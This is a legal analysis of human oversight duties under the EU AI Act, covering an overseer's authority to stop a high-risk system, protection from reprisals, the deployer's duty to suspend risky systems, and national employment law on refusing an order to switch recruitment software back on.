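The comparison has limits, however. Article 22 covers decisions about individuals, so it supports a power to override a rejection better than a power to stop the whole system. The right belongs to the applicant, not to the reviewer. The Dutch authority also wants the organisation to keep final responsibility, which fits a required minimum better than a power held by the reviewer alone.

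### Whether authority includes safety from reprisals

An officer may have written permission to stop the software and still expect to lose their job for doing so. Whether this officer has "authority" is disputed. Sterz and colleagues distinguish a real but unattractive option from a pseudo-option. This distinction suggests that an officer who fears the consequences still has causal power. In its 2025 paper, the EDPS takes a stricter view of what it calls agency, which operators can exercise only if they do not fear implicit or explicit consequences from their organisation for overriding the system.

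The EDPS's 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* turns this into practical measures for EU institutions. The task description should state that operators may override the system. A formal mechanism should also give them "stop-the-line" authority, a term from factory work, so that they can halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic problem, "without risk of reprisal or adverse consequences". The checklist also has a procedure for settling disagreements between overseers, or between a person and a system output with a high confidence level, if necessary by referring them to senior management. It has no procedure for the personnel officer's problem, in which the manager disagrees with the overseer.

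Neither document is an interpretation of the AI Act. The 2025 paper disclaims any legal interpretation, and the checklist is a self-assessment tool that the EDPS did not design for formal compliance checks. Both may still influence how the Act works in the EU's own institutions, because the EDPS is their market surveillance authority.

Under the Dutch authority's more cautious draft, reviewers should not be punished for making a mistake, but the organisation must still be able to check the quality of their work, and incorrect decisions may have consequences. This seems sensible for overseers too, since an employer should be able to deal with an officer who repeatedly stops the software for personal convenience.

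The word "support" in Article 26(2) may help employees more than "authority". An employer could plausibly argue that an overseer who is likely to be disciplined for stopping a system still has the authority to stop it. It would be much harder to argue that a company supports its overseers if it disciplines one for stopping a system in good faith. No court has considered the argument based on "support", and it would be much weaker than an express ban on retaliation.

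### Whom the duty protects and who could enforce it

If Article 26(2) does set a minimum and the company falls short of it, the market surveillance authority could act and ultimately seek a fine. The officer would probably want something quicker, such as a labour court order requiring the company to respect the officer's authority. Such an order is possible only if the officer can rely on Article 26(2) directly.

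Individuals can often enforce an EU regulation against a private company. Air passengers, for example, sue airlines for compensation under a regulation that expressly entitles them to it. Article 26(2) expressly imposes only a duty on the deployer, so a court would have to decide whether anyone else has a corresponding right.

The most helpful precedent for the officer is *Muñoz* (2002). EU regulations required sellers to label table grapes with the correct variety, and a grower wanted to sue competitors who had used the wrong names. The regulations did not mention private lawsuits, but the Court of Justice held that a trader must be able to enforce them against a competitor in civil proceedings. It reasoned that such lawsuits would supplement the work of public inspectors and discourage practices that are often difficult to detect. An informal instruction to leave the stop button alone is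 also difficult to detect, and the overseer will often be the only person who both hears it and knows that it matters.

But the grape standards were partly about fair competition, so the grower was among the people they were meant to serve. In a 2023 case about a Mercedes diesel car with allegedly illegal emissions software, the Court similarly found that the rules on vehicle approval protected individual buyers as well as the environment, partly because the manufacturer gives each buyer a certificate that the car complies. Buyers therefore had to have a right to compensation from the manufacturer. But in *Schmitt* (2017), on defective breast implants, the Court left it to national law whether a patient could sue the inspection body, even though it accepted that the directive's inspection rules aimed to protect patients.

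On this approach, an overseer's claim looks weak. Oversight is meant to reduce risks, and the rights that recruitment software endangers are those of the applicants, whom the officer is there to protect. A rejected applicant with a career break would therefore have a better argument than the officer that Article 26(2) exists for their benefit. Some overseers are also at risk themselves, such as a worker who supervises an AI-controlled machine while standing next to it, and they could argue that the duty protects their own safety.

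The vagueness of "necessary authority" is a smaller obstacle. In *Monte Arcosu* (2001), the Court did not let a farming company rely on a provision in a regulation, because the provision left member states to define who qualified and they had not yet done so. Article 26(2) does not depend on any national measure, and the discretion in paragraph 3 belongs to the deployer. A court can decide whether an overseer had any usable authority without deciding how much would have been ideal.

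Even if the officer could sue, winning might not help them. The company must have an overseer with enough authority, but paragraph 3 lets it choose the person, so it could comply with the judgment by giving that authority to someone else.

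## How EU law protects other staff who must act independently of their employer

The hiring company may be able to respond to an officer who stops the software too often by simply giving the oversight role to someone else. Some other people whose work can bring them into conflict with their employer are harder to replace or overrule because a specific rule protects them. The rule may free them from instructions, shield them from punishment or give them the final decision.

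### The data protection officer

The GDPR requires public bodies, and companies whose core business involves monitoring people or processing sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. This person advises the organisation on data protection law and monitors whether it complies. Under paragraph 3 of *Article 38 Position of the data protection officer*, the organisation must ensure that the officer "does not receive any instructions" on how to carry out these tasks, and the officer "shall not be dismissed or penalised" for performing them. The officer also reports directly to the highest level of management.

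None of this gives the data protection officer the power to stop a system. The officer's tasks under Article 39 are to inform, advise, monitor compliance and cooperate with the regulator. An officer who believed the recruitment software was unlawful could tell the board, and nobody could order them to keep quiet, but the board could leave the software running.

In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained how far the protection from dismissal goes. A German company was outsourcing its legal and data protection functions, so it dismissed its head of legal affairs, who had also been its data protection officer for less than six months. Under German law, an employer can dismiss a data protection officer only for a reason serious enough to justify termination without notice, and the lower courts held that a reorganisation was not such a reason. The Federal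 Labour Court asked whether the GDPR allowed Germany to be this strict.

The Court of Justice held that it did. It read "dismissed or penalised" broadly, to cover any decision that ends the officer's duties, puts them at a disadvantage or amounts to a penalty. The protection covers outside contractors as well as employees, but only when the reason for the decision is the officer's performance of their tasks. Its purpose is to preserve the officer's "functional independence", and the Court said the GDPR does not aim to regulate the employment relationship as a whole. Other protection from dismissal belongs to social policy, where member states may go further than the EU, as long as their rules do not keep in post an officer who is no longer qualified or does not do the job properly.

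The company said it dismissed the officer because of a reorganisation, which had nothing to do with data protection. The GDPR's ban would therefore have helped her only if she could show that this reason was false, but the German rule protected her whatever the reason. An employer could also use a reorganisation to dismiss a troublesome AI overseer. Even if the AI Act forbade dismissing people for stopping a system, the overseer might still have to prove why the company had dismissed them.

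The protection also covers officers who lose the role but keep their job. In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), a company had removed an employee as data protection officer but kept him on its staff. He also chaired the works council, which represents employees, and the data protection authority of the German state of Thuringia had asked for his removal. The Court accepted that Germany could require a serious reason for removing an officer, but said national law may not keep an officer in post if a conflict of interests prevents them from acting independently. Such a conflict may exist if the officer's other duties lead them to determine "the objectives and methods" of processing personal data, because the officer is supposed to review those decisions. National courts have to assess this case by case.

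The ruling is a problem for any company that hopes to give its AI overseer independence by appointing its data protection officer to the role. Halting the recruitment software once probably does not amount to determining how the company processes applicants' data, but deciding every day which scores to use and when the software should run comes much closer to it. The GDPR also protects the officer only in their data protection tasks, which do not include overseeing an AI system. A data protection officer can be independent partly because they do not run the processing, whereas an AI overseer has to be able to intervene in it.

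### The compliance person at a medical device maker

The EU's medical devices law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), requires manufacturers to have a "person responsible for regulatory compliance", though small firms may use someone from outside. Under Article 15, this person must ensure, among other things, that the manufacturer properly checks devices before releasing them, keeps the technical documentation up to date and reports serious incidents. Paragraph 5 provides that the person "shall suffer no disadvantage within the manufacturer's organisation" in relation to "the proper fulfilment" of these duties, whether or not they are an employee.

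The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Article 15 of the medical device regulation* (2023) gives dismissal and penalties as examples of a disadvantage, and states that the manufacturer remains responsible for demonstrating a device's conformity. Representatives of all the member states endorsed the guidance, but it does not bind courts. Article 15 does not forbid the manufacturer to give the compliance person instructions, nor does it state that their objection blocks a device's release. It is therefore best understood as protecting someone who insists on the proper checks, while leaving the commercial decision to the company.

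The word "proper" limits the protection. A manufacturer could argue that a compliance person who held up every release for trivial reasons was not fulfilling their duties properly. A similar clause for AI overseers would need the same kind of limit, or it would protect someone who stopped the software because they disliked using it.

If a smart insulin pump has a dangerous fault, Article 15 of the Medical Device Regulation protects the manufacturer's compliance officer for insisting on reporting it. Neither Article 15 nor the AI Act's oversight rules contain an equivalent clause for a hospital doctor who stops the pump's automatic dosing because of the same fault.

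The Commission proposed changes to the compliance person's role in December 2025. They would replace the detailed qualification requirements with a general one and loosen the rule on how available the person must be to small firms, according to the UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*. The changes it describes do not affect the protection from disadvantage. The proposal was still before the European Parliament in July 2026, when the lead member published a draft report with more than 130 amendments, as Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?* reports.

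### The ship's master

The clearest example of a power that an employer may not cancel comes from an international treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Under Regulation 34-1 of its Chapter V, as shipinspection.eu reproduces it, the shipowner, the charterer, the operating company and anyone else "shall not prevent or restrict the master" who makes or carries out a decision that the master, as a professional, considers necessary to keep people safe at sea and to protect the marine environment.

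The wording closes several gaps in Article 26(2) of the AI Act. It applies to the employer and to everyone else who might put pressure on the master. It protects "executing" a decision as well as taking it, so an owner cannot let the master decide to turn back and then order the ship to continue. The test is the master's own professional judgement, so the owner cannot avoid the rule merely by judging the weather differently.

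The master's power has limits, however. *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997*, which implemented an earlier version of the rule in the UK, preserved the powers of pilots and harbour masters, so the master's decision was final against the owner but did not override them. Regulation 34-1 also does not mention dismissal. A threat of dismissal during the voyage would probably "restrict" the master, but an owner who waited until the ship was in port to end the contract would not obviously breach the regulation. The master would then have to rely on other law.

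If the personnel officer had a similar power, the head of personnel could not switch the software back on while the officer judged that it had to stay off. This comparison needs caution, because a master commands the whole ship and may have to act in a storm before anyone ashore can give a sensible answer, while the personnel officer can easily ask someone in the same building. The analogy is better for systems that can injure someone within minutes, such as the insulin pump, than for software that sorts job applications.

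### Overseers on labour platforms

The closest match to the AI Act overseer is in *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, which covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing services. Under Article 10(2), the people who oversee a platform's automated decisions must have the "competence, training and authority" to do so, including for overriding those decisions. Article 10(2) also protects them from dismissal, discipline and "other adverse treatment" for doing this work. The platform keeps the final decision on the system itself. If oversight reveals a high risk of discrimination, Article 10(3) requires the platform to take the necessary steps, which may include ceasing to use the system. Article 23 makes it easier for people who work through a platform to prove that it dismissed them for exercising their rights, but it does not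 extend to the platform's overseers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The directive also covers recruitment decisions, so someone who oversees software that selects couriers for a delivery platform should be protected, but the personnel officer, who may oversee the same software at an ordinary company, is not.

### Whether the omission was deliberate

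The table compares what each rule expressly provides, leaving aside national law.

| Person | Freedom from instructions | Protection from penalty | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection officer | Yes, on data protection tasks | Yes, including removal from the role | No; advises and monitors |
| Compliance person at a device maker | Not mentioned | Yes, for properly fulfilling their duties | Not mentioned |
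| Ship's master | Yes, in effect, on safety decisions | Not mentioned | Yes, on safety and the marine environment |
| Overseer on a labour platform | Not mentioned | Yes | Can override decisions; the platform decides whether to drop the system |
| AI Act overseer | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; must have the "necessary" authority |

Lawyers who argue *a contrario* infer from a clause in one law that its absence from another was intended. Here the argument is that the EU's legislators had already protected the data protection officer in 2016, the compliance person in 2017 and the platform overseer in 2024, so they knew how to write such a clause and chose not to include one for the AI Act overseer.

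The Platform Work Directive provides the best evidence that "authority" in the AI Act doesn't include protection from dismissal. The Parliament and the Council adopted the directive a little over four months after the AI Act, and used almost the same words about competence, training and authority. The sentence after those words protects overseers from dismissal, and would add nothing if "authority" already included that protection. Article 11 of the directive also requires the necessary competence, training and authority for the contact people with whom workers can discuss an automated decision, but doesn't protect them from dismissal. It is therefore difficult to argue that the phrase implies this protection. An article in the National Law Review similarly describes the directive as going further than the AI Act on human oversight, although its first example is the duty to evaluate the effects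 of automated decisions every two years.

Legislators left Article 26 unchanged when they later passed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This adds little to the argument, because a law meant to postpone and simplify the rules was unlikely to add a duty on employers.

The main counterargument is that the AI Act was the wrong place for an employment rule. Its main legal basis, which the Omnibus also cites, is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise rules for the internal market. The Platform Work Directive, by contrast, rests partly on Article 153, which concerns working conditions. As the Court explained in *Leistritz*, general protection from dismissal belongs to social policy, where the EU sets minimum requirements through directives. Article 26(3) of the AI Act also leaves the deployer's duties under other EU and national law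 untouched, and these may include duties under workplace safety law. On this view, the legislators left the overseer's job security to other laws and did not mean to deny it.

This explains why the AI Act has no general code on dismissing overseers, but it does not fully explain why the Act has no narrow clause protecting them. The UK Government notes that the medical devices regulation also rests on Article 114, together with a provision on public health, but that regulation protects the compliance person. The GDPR is not an employment law, yet in *Leistritz* the Court treated protection that preserves a data protection officer's functional independence as part of data protection law. By the same reasoning, the legislators could probably have protected overseers from punishment for justifiably stopping a system without turning the AI Act into an employment law.

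The medical devices clause covers the manufacturer's own staff, whereas the AI Act overseer usually works for the manufacturer's customer. But the AI Act already regulates that customer and specifies what its overseers need, so adding a sentence to Article 26 to protect them would not have been a large step.

Another possible explanation is the number of people involved. A ship has one master, and a company usually has one data protection officer, but a bank could have several hundred loan officers who count as overseers. If the bank could not instruct them on how to oversee the scoring system, it would struggle to treat applicants consistently. This is a good reason not to give every overseer a data protection officer's freedom from instructions, but a much weaker reason to leave out protection from punishment, which the Platform Work Directive gives to all of a platform's overseers, however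 many there are.

The omission is enough to show that Article 26(2) does not itself forbid instructions or reprisals. The Court inferred the data protection officer's independence from several express rules and from a recital that refers to performing tasks "in an independent manner". The AI Act has no such rules for overseers, and the recitals that mention their authority do not mention independence. A court that read these protections into the word "authority" would be taking over the legislators' role.

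The argument does not show that the legislators wanted employers to be free to punish overseers. The drafting history gives no sign of a rejected proposal to make overseers independent, and the absence of a clause is weaker evidence of intention when nobody proposed it than when negotiators removed it. The omission also does not prevent a member state from protecting overseers under its own law, as Germany does with data protection officers.

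The directive treats the power to override automated decisions as part of an overseer's authority, and recital 47 calls it a "right". If "authority" has the same meaning in the AI Act, a company that forbids its overseer to change any result cannot claim that the overseer has the necessary authority. That would support reading Article 26(2) as a required minimum. The directive is less helpful to the overseer on stopping the whole system, because it leaves the decision to discontinue a system to the platform. But permanently discontinuing a system is a much bigger decision than pausing it for an afternoon to check why it is rejecting applicants with career breaks.

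## When the Act itself requires the system to stop

Even if an overseer's authority ultimately comes from the employer, the employer can't always choose to keep the system running. The AI Act sometimes requires the deployer to stop using a system, or forbids it to act on the system's output. Depending on the case, the overseer's judgment matters a great deal or not at all.

| Situation | What triggers the stop | What has to stop |
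|---|---|---|
| The system may present a risk (Article 26(5)) | Facts known to the deployer, often through its overseer | All use of the system |
| Nobody has properly confirmed a biometric match (Article 14(5)) | The lack of two separate confirmations | Any action based on the match |
| A public body finds that a system is unregistered (Article 26(8)) | A missing database entry | All use of the system |
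| A court refuses to authorise a police biometric search (Article 26(10)) | The court's decision | The search in question |
| A regulator intervenes (Article 79) | The regulator's order | Whatever the order covers |

### The duty to suspend

Article 26(5) matters most for the recruitment case, because it applies to private companies and does not depend on an outside decision. It requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use. If the deployer has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may result in it "presenting a risk", it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and it "shall suspend the use of that system". The law firm Steptoe, in a guide for deployers, also reads the suspension as mandatory.

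Article 26(5) has no exception for cost or deadlines. The company also cannot rely on its freedom to organise its own resources, because Article 26(3) applies that freedom only to paragraphs 1 and 2, and the European Commission's text has no similar provision limiting paragraph 5.

The Act applies "without undue delay" to the duty to inform but sets no separate time limit for the duty to suspend. The head of personnel might therefore argue that the company can finish the current hiring round first. This argument is weak because suspending the system after the rejections have gone out protects none of the people who received them.

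Read literally, the duty to suspend covers only problems that arise when the system is used as instructed. It therefore does not apply if the company caused the problem by setting the rejection threshold far above the level the provider recommends. The company would be breaching its separate duty under Article 26(1) to follow the instructions, but it could fix that by correcting the threshold, without suspending the software.

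### What counts as a risk

A high-risk system does not automatically "present a risk". Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 79* takes the phrase's meaning from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a general law on the surveillance of products. A product presents a risk if it could harm certain protected interests "to a degree which goes beyond that considered reasonable and acceptable" for its intended purpose or its normal or foreseeable use. For AI systems, these interests are people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

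A smart insulin pump always carries some danger, so a dose that is slightly off but within its maker's declared range would not normally meet this test, while a fault that corrupts the blood readings would. Nobody needs to have been harmed, because the definition refers to a product's potential to cause harm. Article 26(5) does not require a "serious risk", the 2019 regulation's stricter category for dangers that call for rapid action by the authorities.

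The test is harder to apply to recruitment software, because no rule sets how unequal its results may be. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), on the reporting of serious incidents, treats a breach of fundamental rights as reportable only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale. Its first example is a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. If such exclusion counts as a serious incident, a system that may be causing it should also count as presenting a risk.

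However, EU equality law does not protect people with career breaks as such, but it does prohibit a neutral criterion that puts women at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify it objectively. The officer therefore has a much stronger case if the officer can use the figures to show that the software rejects more women than comparable men, and not just that it rejects people with career breaks.

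The draft interprets the incident rules but not the duty to suspend. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines covered only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on compliance duties would follow.

### When the company knows what its overseer knows

A company cannot easily escape the duty in Article 26(5) by declining to form an opinion. Under Article 24, which Osborne Clarke reprints, a distributor must act if it "considers or has reason to consider", based on the information it holds, that a system breaks the rules. Deployers need only have reason to consider that there may be a risk, so the duty depends on whether good reasons exist, even if management finds them unconvincing. The threshold also looks lower than the one for regulators, who need "sufficient reason" before they have to evaluate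 a system under Article 79(2). These differences in drafting are small, so they can support an argument but are not enough on their own.

A company can have reasons only through the people who work for it, and the Act has no rule on whose knowledge counts. There is a strong case for counting the overseer's knowledge. The company must monitor the system and assign people to oversee it, and Article 14(4)(a) requires the provider to enable those people to detect anomalies. The company monitors the system mainly through its overseers. If their knowledge did not count as the company's, it could appoint an excellent overseer and still not be treated as knowing about a problem the overseer had found.

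Medical device law has a more explicit rule. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2023-3* (2023) explains when manufacturers must report serious incidents. According to the version that Casus Consulting reproduces, a manufacturer becomes aware on the date its "first employee or representative" receives information about a potentially serious incident, even if no manager has been told. The Commission's draft guidance on AI incidents already takes its examples of serious harm to health from a later version of this document, so the Commission could plausibly adopt the awareness rule too.

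The comparison is limited because the medical device guidance is not binding, covers manufacturers and not the hospitals that use their products, and determines when a reporting period starts, not when someone must switch a device off. A large employer could also reasonably object if a passing remark by any of its ten thousand staff counted as its own knowledge. That objection is much weaker when the remark comes from the person it appointed to look for such problems.

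The Court of Justice took a similar approach to company fines under the GDPR in a 2023 case about the German property firm Deutsche Wohnen, holding that a regulator may fine a company even if its management did not know of the infringement. That ruling concerns penalties, but it would make it harder for the hiring company to defend itself by saying that the officer never told the board.

### Whether a logged stop is enough

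An overseer's reasons for stopping a system matter more than the log entry recording the stop, which proves very little because overseers may also stop a system for maintenance or by mistake. Suppose the officer adds a note that the software rejected 45 of 50 applicants with a career break, most of them women, but only 20 of 50 similarly qualified applicants without one. The company now has specific written evidence of possible discrimination, which should be enough to give it "reason to consider" that there is a risk, although no court has ruled on the point. A note that read only "I don't trust these rankings" would probably not be enough, but a company with a duty to monitor could hardly ignore it.

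The software's automatic logs may not show why an overseer intervened. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep these logs for at least six months, as far as they control them, but does not require them to record the overseer's reasons. An explanation given over the phone could inform the company just as well as a written one, but it would be much harder to prove a year later.

The officer's view on whether the risk exists is not final. Article 26(5) addresses the deployer, so the company makes the first assessment and may leave it to the head of personnel, who must base the decision on the evidence. A check showing that the rejected applicants all lacked a licence the job requires may remove the reason for suspending the software, but the hiring deadline does not. Because the duty arises when use "may" result in a risk, the company should check while the software is off.

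A regulator or court can later decide that the company got this wrong, so a documented stop changes the employer's legal position. Restarting the software was largely a matter of internal organisation before the stop, but restarting it afterwards without a real answer to the officer's evidence risks breaching Article 26(5). Whether the officer may refuse an unlawful order to restart it depends on employment law.

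The Act has no rule on how a suspension ends. The company does not need the regulator's permission or the overseer's agreement, so it can presumably resume use once it no longer has reason to suspect a risk. Until then, a partial measure, such as leaving the software on while the officer rereads the rejections, is unlikely to be enough because it does not suspend the software's use.

The head of personnel might want a quick repair, asking the provider to remove career breaks from the scoring so that work can carry on the same afternoon. But if the discrimination amounts to a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft lists configuration changes among the alterations to consider.

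A deployer that identifies a serious incident must also immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the regulators. Article 73(2), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the provider to report to the regulator within 15 days after it "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Shorter periods apply to deaths and some other cases. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer instead.

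The finding that obliges the hiring company to suspend the software also obliges it to tell the regulator, so a manager who wants to avoid attention has a motive to record the officer's stop as a "technical pause". The officer's note would then be the best evidence that the stop was not technical.

Banks have a partial exemption. If EU financial services law already regulates a bank's internal governance, complying with those rules counts as fulfilling the monitoring duty in Article 26(5). The exemption mentions only monitoring, so a bank whose loan officer finds that the credit-scoring system may be discriminating should still have to suspend it.

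### Two people to confirm a biometric match

Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification. Recital 17 describes this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. For example, a football stadium could compare faces at the gates with photographs of banned fans, if national law allowed it. Unlocking a phone with one's face is different because the phone only checks that one person is who they claim to be.

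If the stadium's system reports a match, the club may not turn the visitor away until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" the identification. Two people must check because a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person concerned, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*. They may come from different organisations, and one may be the person operating the system. The procedure can be simple, since it may be enough for the logs to record each verification automatically.

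This arrangement reverses the overseer's usual position. The personnel officer has to act to stop the recruitment software, which otherwise keeps running. At the stadium, nothing may happen to the visitor until two people have acted, which makes them a gate rather than a switch in Baum and Laux's terms. If only two are on duty, either can block the decision by refusing.

The refusal is still not a personal veto, because Article 14(5) requires confirmation by "at least two" people and does not forbid the club to get the missing confirmation from a third. Ordering the person to confirm the match would be harder to defend, because someone who confirms on a manager's order has not "separately verified" it. The cameras may also keep scanning other visitors, because the paragraph blocks action on an unconfirmed match but does not stop the system.

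Paragraph 5, like the rest of Article 14, formally binds the provider, but recital 73 states directly that the deployer may not act without the two confirmations.

The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The police may then act on a match that only one person has checked, although a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refused entry. They still need a competent overseer with authority under Article 26(2), and under Article 26(10) they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match from recorded footage.

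### Stops that do not depend on the overseer

Public authorities and EU bodies must check that any high-risk system they plan to use is registered in the EU's database of such systems. If it is not, Article 26(8) forbids them to use it and requires them to inform the provider or distributor. If the hiring organisation were a city council, a clerk who found no entry for the recruitment software would have shown that the council could not use it, without having to judge whether it discriminates. Article 26(8) refers to systems that an authority "envisages" using, so it is less clear how it applies to one already in use, but an authority would struggle to explain why it may keep using a system it could not lawfully have started using.

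Staff exercise even less judgment when authorisation for a police search is refused. Police who need authorisation to search recorded footage for a suspect may request it after they have started, without undue delay and within 48 hours, so the search may already be running when authorisation is refused. They must then stop it immediately and delete the personal data linked to it. They may continue other searches that have their own authorisation. Police do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence, so no outside body can refuse those searches.

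The market surveillance authority can intervene against any high-risk system, including the recruitment software. If it has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it finds a breach, it must require the "relevant operator", which can include the deployer, to correct the problem or to withdraw or recall the system. The operator has at most 15 working days, or less if another product law sets a shorter period. A recall can mean disabling software that customers already use. If the operator does not do enough, the authority must take provisional measures, such as prohibiting or restricting the system on the national market.

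An employee who switches a system off after a court refuses to allow its use or a regulator prohibits it is carrying out a decision that the employer must obey. The head of personnel may think the regulator is wrong, but has to challenge the order through legal channels. When the stop begins with the employee's own suspicion of a risk, the company can dispute it internally and may persuade itself that there is no risk.

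Intervention by a regulator is slower, though. The evaluation has no fixed length, and the 15 working days begin only after it ends, so a company with a hiring deadline a week away could finish the round first. The regulator also has to learn about the problem. If the company does not report it, the officer or a rejected applicant may have to, and either can submit a complaint under Article 85.

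## When the employer orders the system switched back on

Suppose the head of personnel is not convinced by the officer's note about the rejected applicants and orders the software switched back on. No regulator knows about the stop yet. Whether the officer has to comply depends on national employment law, because the AI Act has no rule on restarting a system or refusing instructions. But the Act can make the manager's order unlawful.

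### The right of direction in Germany

Section 106 of Germany's Trade Regulation Act (*Gewerbeordnung*) lets employers determine the content, place and time of work at their reasonable discretion, within the limits set by the employment contract, collective agreements, statutes and works agreements (binding agreements between an employer and its works council). An order must therefore be lawful and take fair account of the employee's interests. Operating recruitment software is ordinary work for a personnel officer, so an order to switch it on is normally valid.

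German judges disagreed until 2017 about orders that fail the fairness test. In 2012, one division of the Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's Federal Labour Court, held that employees had to follow an unfair order until a court issued a final ruling that it did not bind them. This did not apply to void orders, as *Weisungsrecht des Arbeitgebers* (2018), a presentation by the German welfare association Der Paritätische, points out.

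In October 2017, another division of the Bundesarbeitsgericht rejected the 2012 rule (*10 AZR 330/16*). An employer had tried to end a conflict in a team in Dortmund by sending one of its members to Berlin for six months, and gave him two formal warnings when he did not go. The court found the order unfair, so he did not have to obey it even provisionally, and the employer had to remove the warnings from his file. The court reasoned that if employees had to obey first and sue later, employers could give unfair orders without risk to themselves. The division responsible for the 2012 ruling had already given up its view.

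An employee who refuses an order still takes a risk, because a court may later find that the order was valid. The employer may then impose sanctions and owes no pay for the work not done. If the court sides with the employee, the employer generally has to pay for the lost time and cannot require the employee to make it up.

The employer has to prove that the order was reasonable. The court reviews the result of the employer's decision, not the reasoning behind it, so a restart isn't unlawful merely because it was ordered to meet a hiring deadline, even if that is a poor reason. The court judges the decision as of the time when the employer had to make it, so the officer has good reason to give the manager the rejection figures beforehand.

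Employees who mistakenly believe they may refuse an instruction can lose their jobs, as the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *2 AZR 273/12* (2013) shows. A gas-market analyst believed that her contract required results, not a fixed number of hours. In some weeks she worked only two or three hours, despite repeated demands that she work 38. She asked a court to declare that she did not owe those hours, and her employer dismissed her without notice while that lawsuit was pending. The Bundesarbeitsgericht upheld the dismissal. The duty to obey depends on the objective legal position, and going to court does not suspend it, because employers might otherwise have to wait years. A mistake about the law is excusable only if the employee had no reason to expect to lose, and careful research and proper legal advice are not enough to meet that standard.

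The Bundesarbeitsgericht held in *2 AZR 569/14* (2015) that employees who wrongly claim a legal right to withhold their work can also be dismissed without notice.

This test is particularly hard for AI overseers to meet. No court has interpreted Article 26, so an officer who relies on it can hardly claim to have had no reason to expect to lose. But even an avoidable mistake can count in the employee's favour when the court weighs both sides' interests, and the employer may dismiss without notice only if it cannot reasonably be expected to use a milder response. An officer who refuses one order and explains why in writing is in a much better position than an analyst who was hundreds of hours short.

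An officer who suspects discrimination but cannot prove it might appeal to conscience. The closest guidance is the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Kündigung wegen Glaubenskonflikts* (2011), which concerned a sincere religious objection to an instruction. In such a case, the employer can exceed its discretion by insisting on the instruction, and refusing is then not a culpable breach of duty. The employer may still be able to dismiss the employee on personal grounds, which in German law require no fault, so an officer who refused for reasons of conscience might still lose the job.

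### France and Spain

Chirez's *Pouvoir de direction des personnes en droit français du travail* explains that French courts base the employer's power on the employment contract, and that the employee's rights to criticise and to refuse limit it. LégiSocial, a French site on payroll and employment law, reports that an employer dismissed a lorry driver for gross misconduct in 2008 after he refused an instruction that would have extended his working day to at least 12 hours and 37 minutes. The appeal court sided with the employer, but France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, held that his refusal could not justify dismissal.

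The personnel officer could use the same argument against an unlawful restart. But working-time limits protect the driver himself, while the rules on high-risk recruitment software mainly protect applicants, and a French court might be slower to excuse an employee who refuses an order for other people's sake. If the order turns out to be lawful, the employee can be dismissed for refusing it, as in Germany.

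Spain is less favourable to employees who refuse. Article 5(c) of its Workers' Statute requires them to follow instructions that the employer gives in the regular exercise of its managerial powers. Spanish courts have traditionally expected an employee who doubts an order to obey first and complain afterwards, much as the German court did in 2012, unless the order is manifestly unlawful, dangerous or degrading. A statistical pattern in rejected CVs may not be obvious enough to make a restart manifestly unlawful, so a Spanish officer would be wiser to comply under written protest and go to the regulator.

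### What makes a restart unlawful

Switching a system back on does not in itself breach the AI Act. Article 14(4)(e) does not specify how long a halted system must stay off. Overseers will sometimes stop a system over a problem that turns out to be harmless, and somebody has to be able to restart it.

Restarting the system is a breach if the risk that justified the stop still exists, because the duty to suspend in Article 26(5) then applies. Even the German employers' federation, BDA, tells companies in *EU AI Act* (2026) that they must suspend a system if they have good reason to assume that it creates a disproportionate risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

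Restarting the system without working human oversight is also a breach. The duty to assign competent overseers with authority applies whenever the company uses the system, so having had an overseer before the restart is not enough. If the manager blocks the officer's account and restarts the software, and nobody else can intervene, the company breaches Article 26(2) even if every ranking the software produces is fair.

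The provider's instructions for use may set further conditions for a restart. After a stop for suspected bias, they might require the deployer to examine a sample of results or contact the provider first. Because deployers must follow the instructions, skipping a required step would be a breach whether or not the software discriminates. This is the easiest objection for the officer to prove, since it needs only the instructions and the time of the restart.

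Equality law, which already applies, can also make the restart unlawful. EU law treats an instruction to discriminate as a form of discrimination. Under section 16 of Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, an employer may not penalise an employee for refusing an instruction that breaches the Act's employment rules, which also protect job applicants. This protects the officer only if the order would in fact lead to unlawful discrimination.

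The officer does not need a personal right under the AI Act to use these arguments. A lawsuit to enforce Article 26(2) might fail because the duty exists for the applicants' benefit, but an officer defending a refusal only has to show that the order was unlawful, even if the rule protects someone else. *Datenschutz bei KI-Projekten in der bayerischen Verwaltung* (Guttenberg, Kram and colleagues, 2026), guidance from Bavaria's data protection commissioner, goes further and states that anyone can rely on the Act's directly applicable provisions before national courts.

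An employer could reply that Article 26 binds only the company, so the officer breaks no law by switching the system back on. This argument is weak if switching it on is how the company resumes its unlawful use, but no court has considered it.

### The recruitment case in five versions

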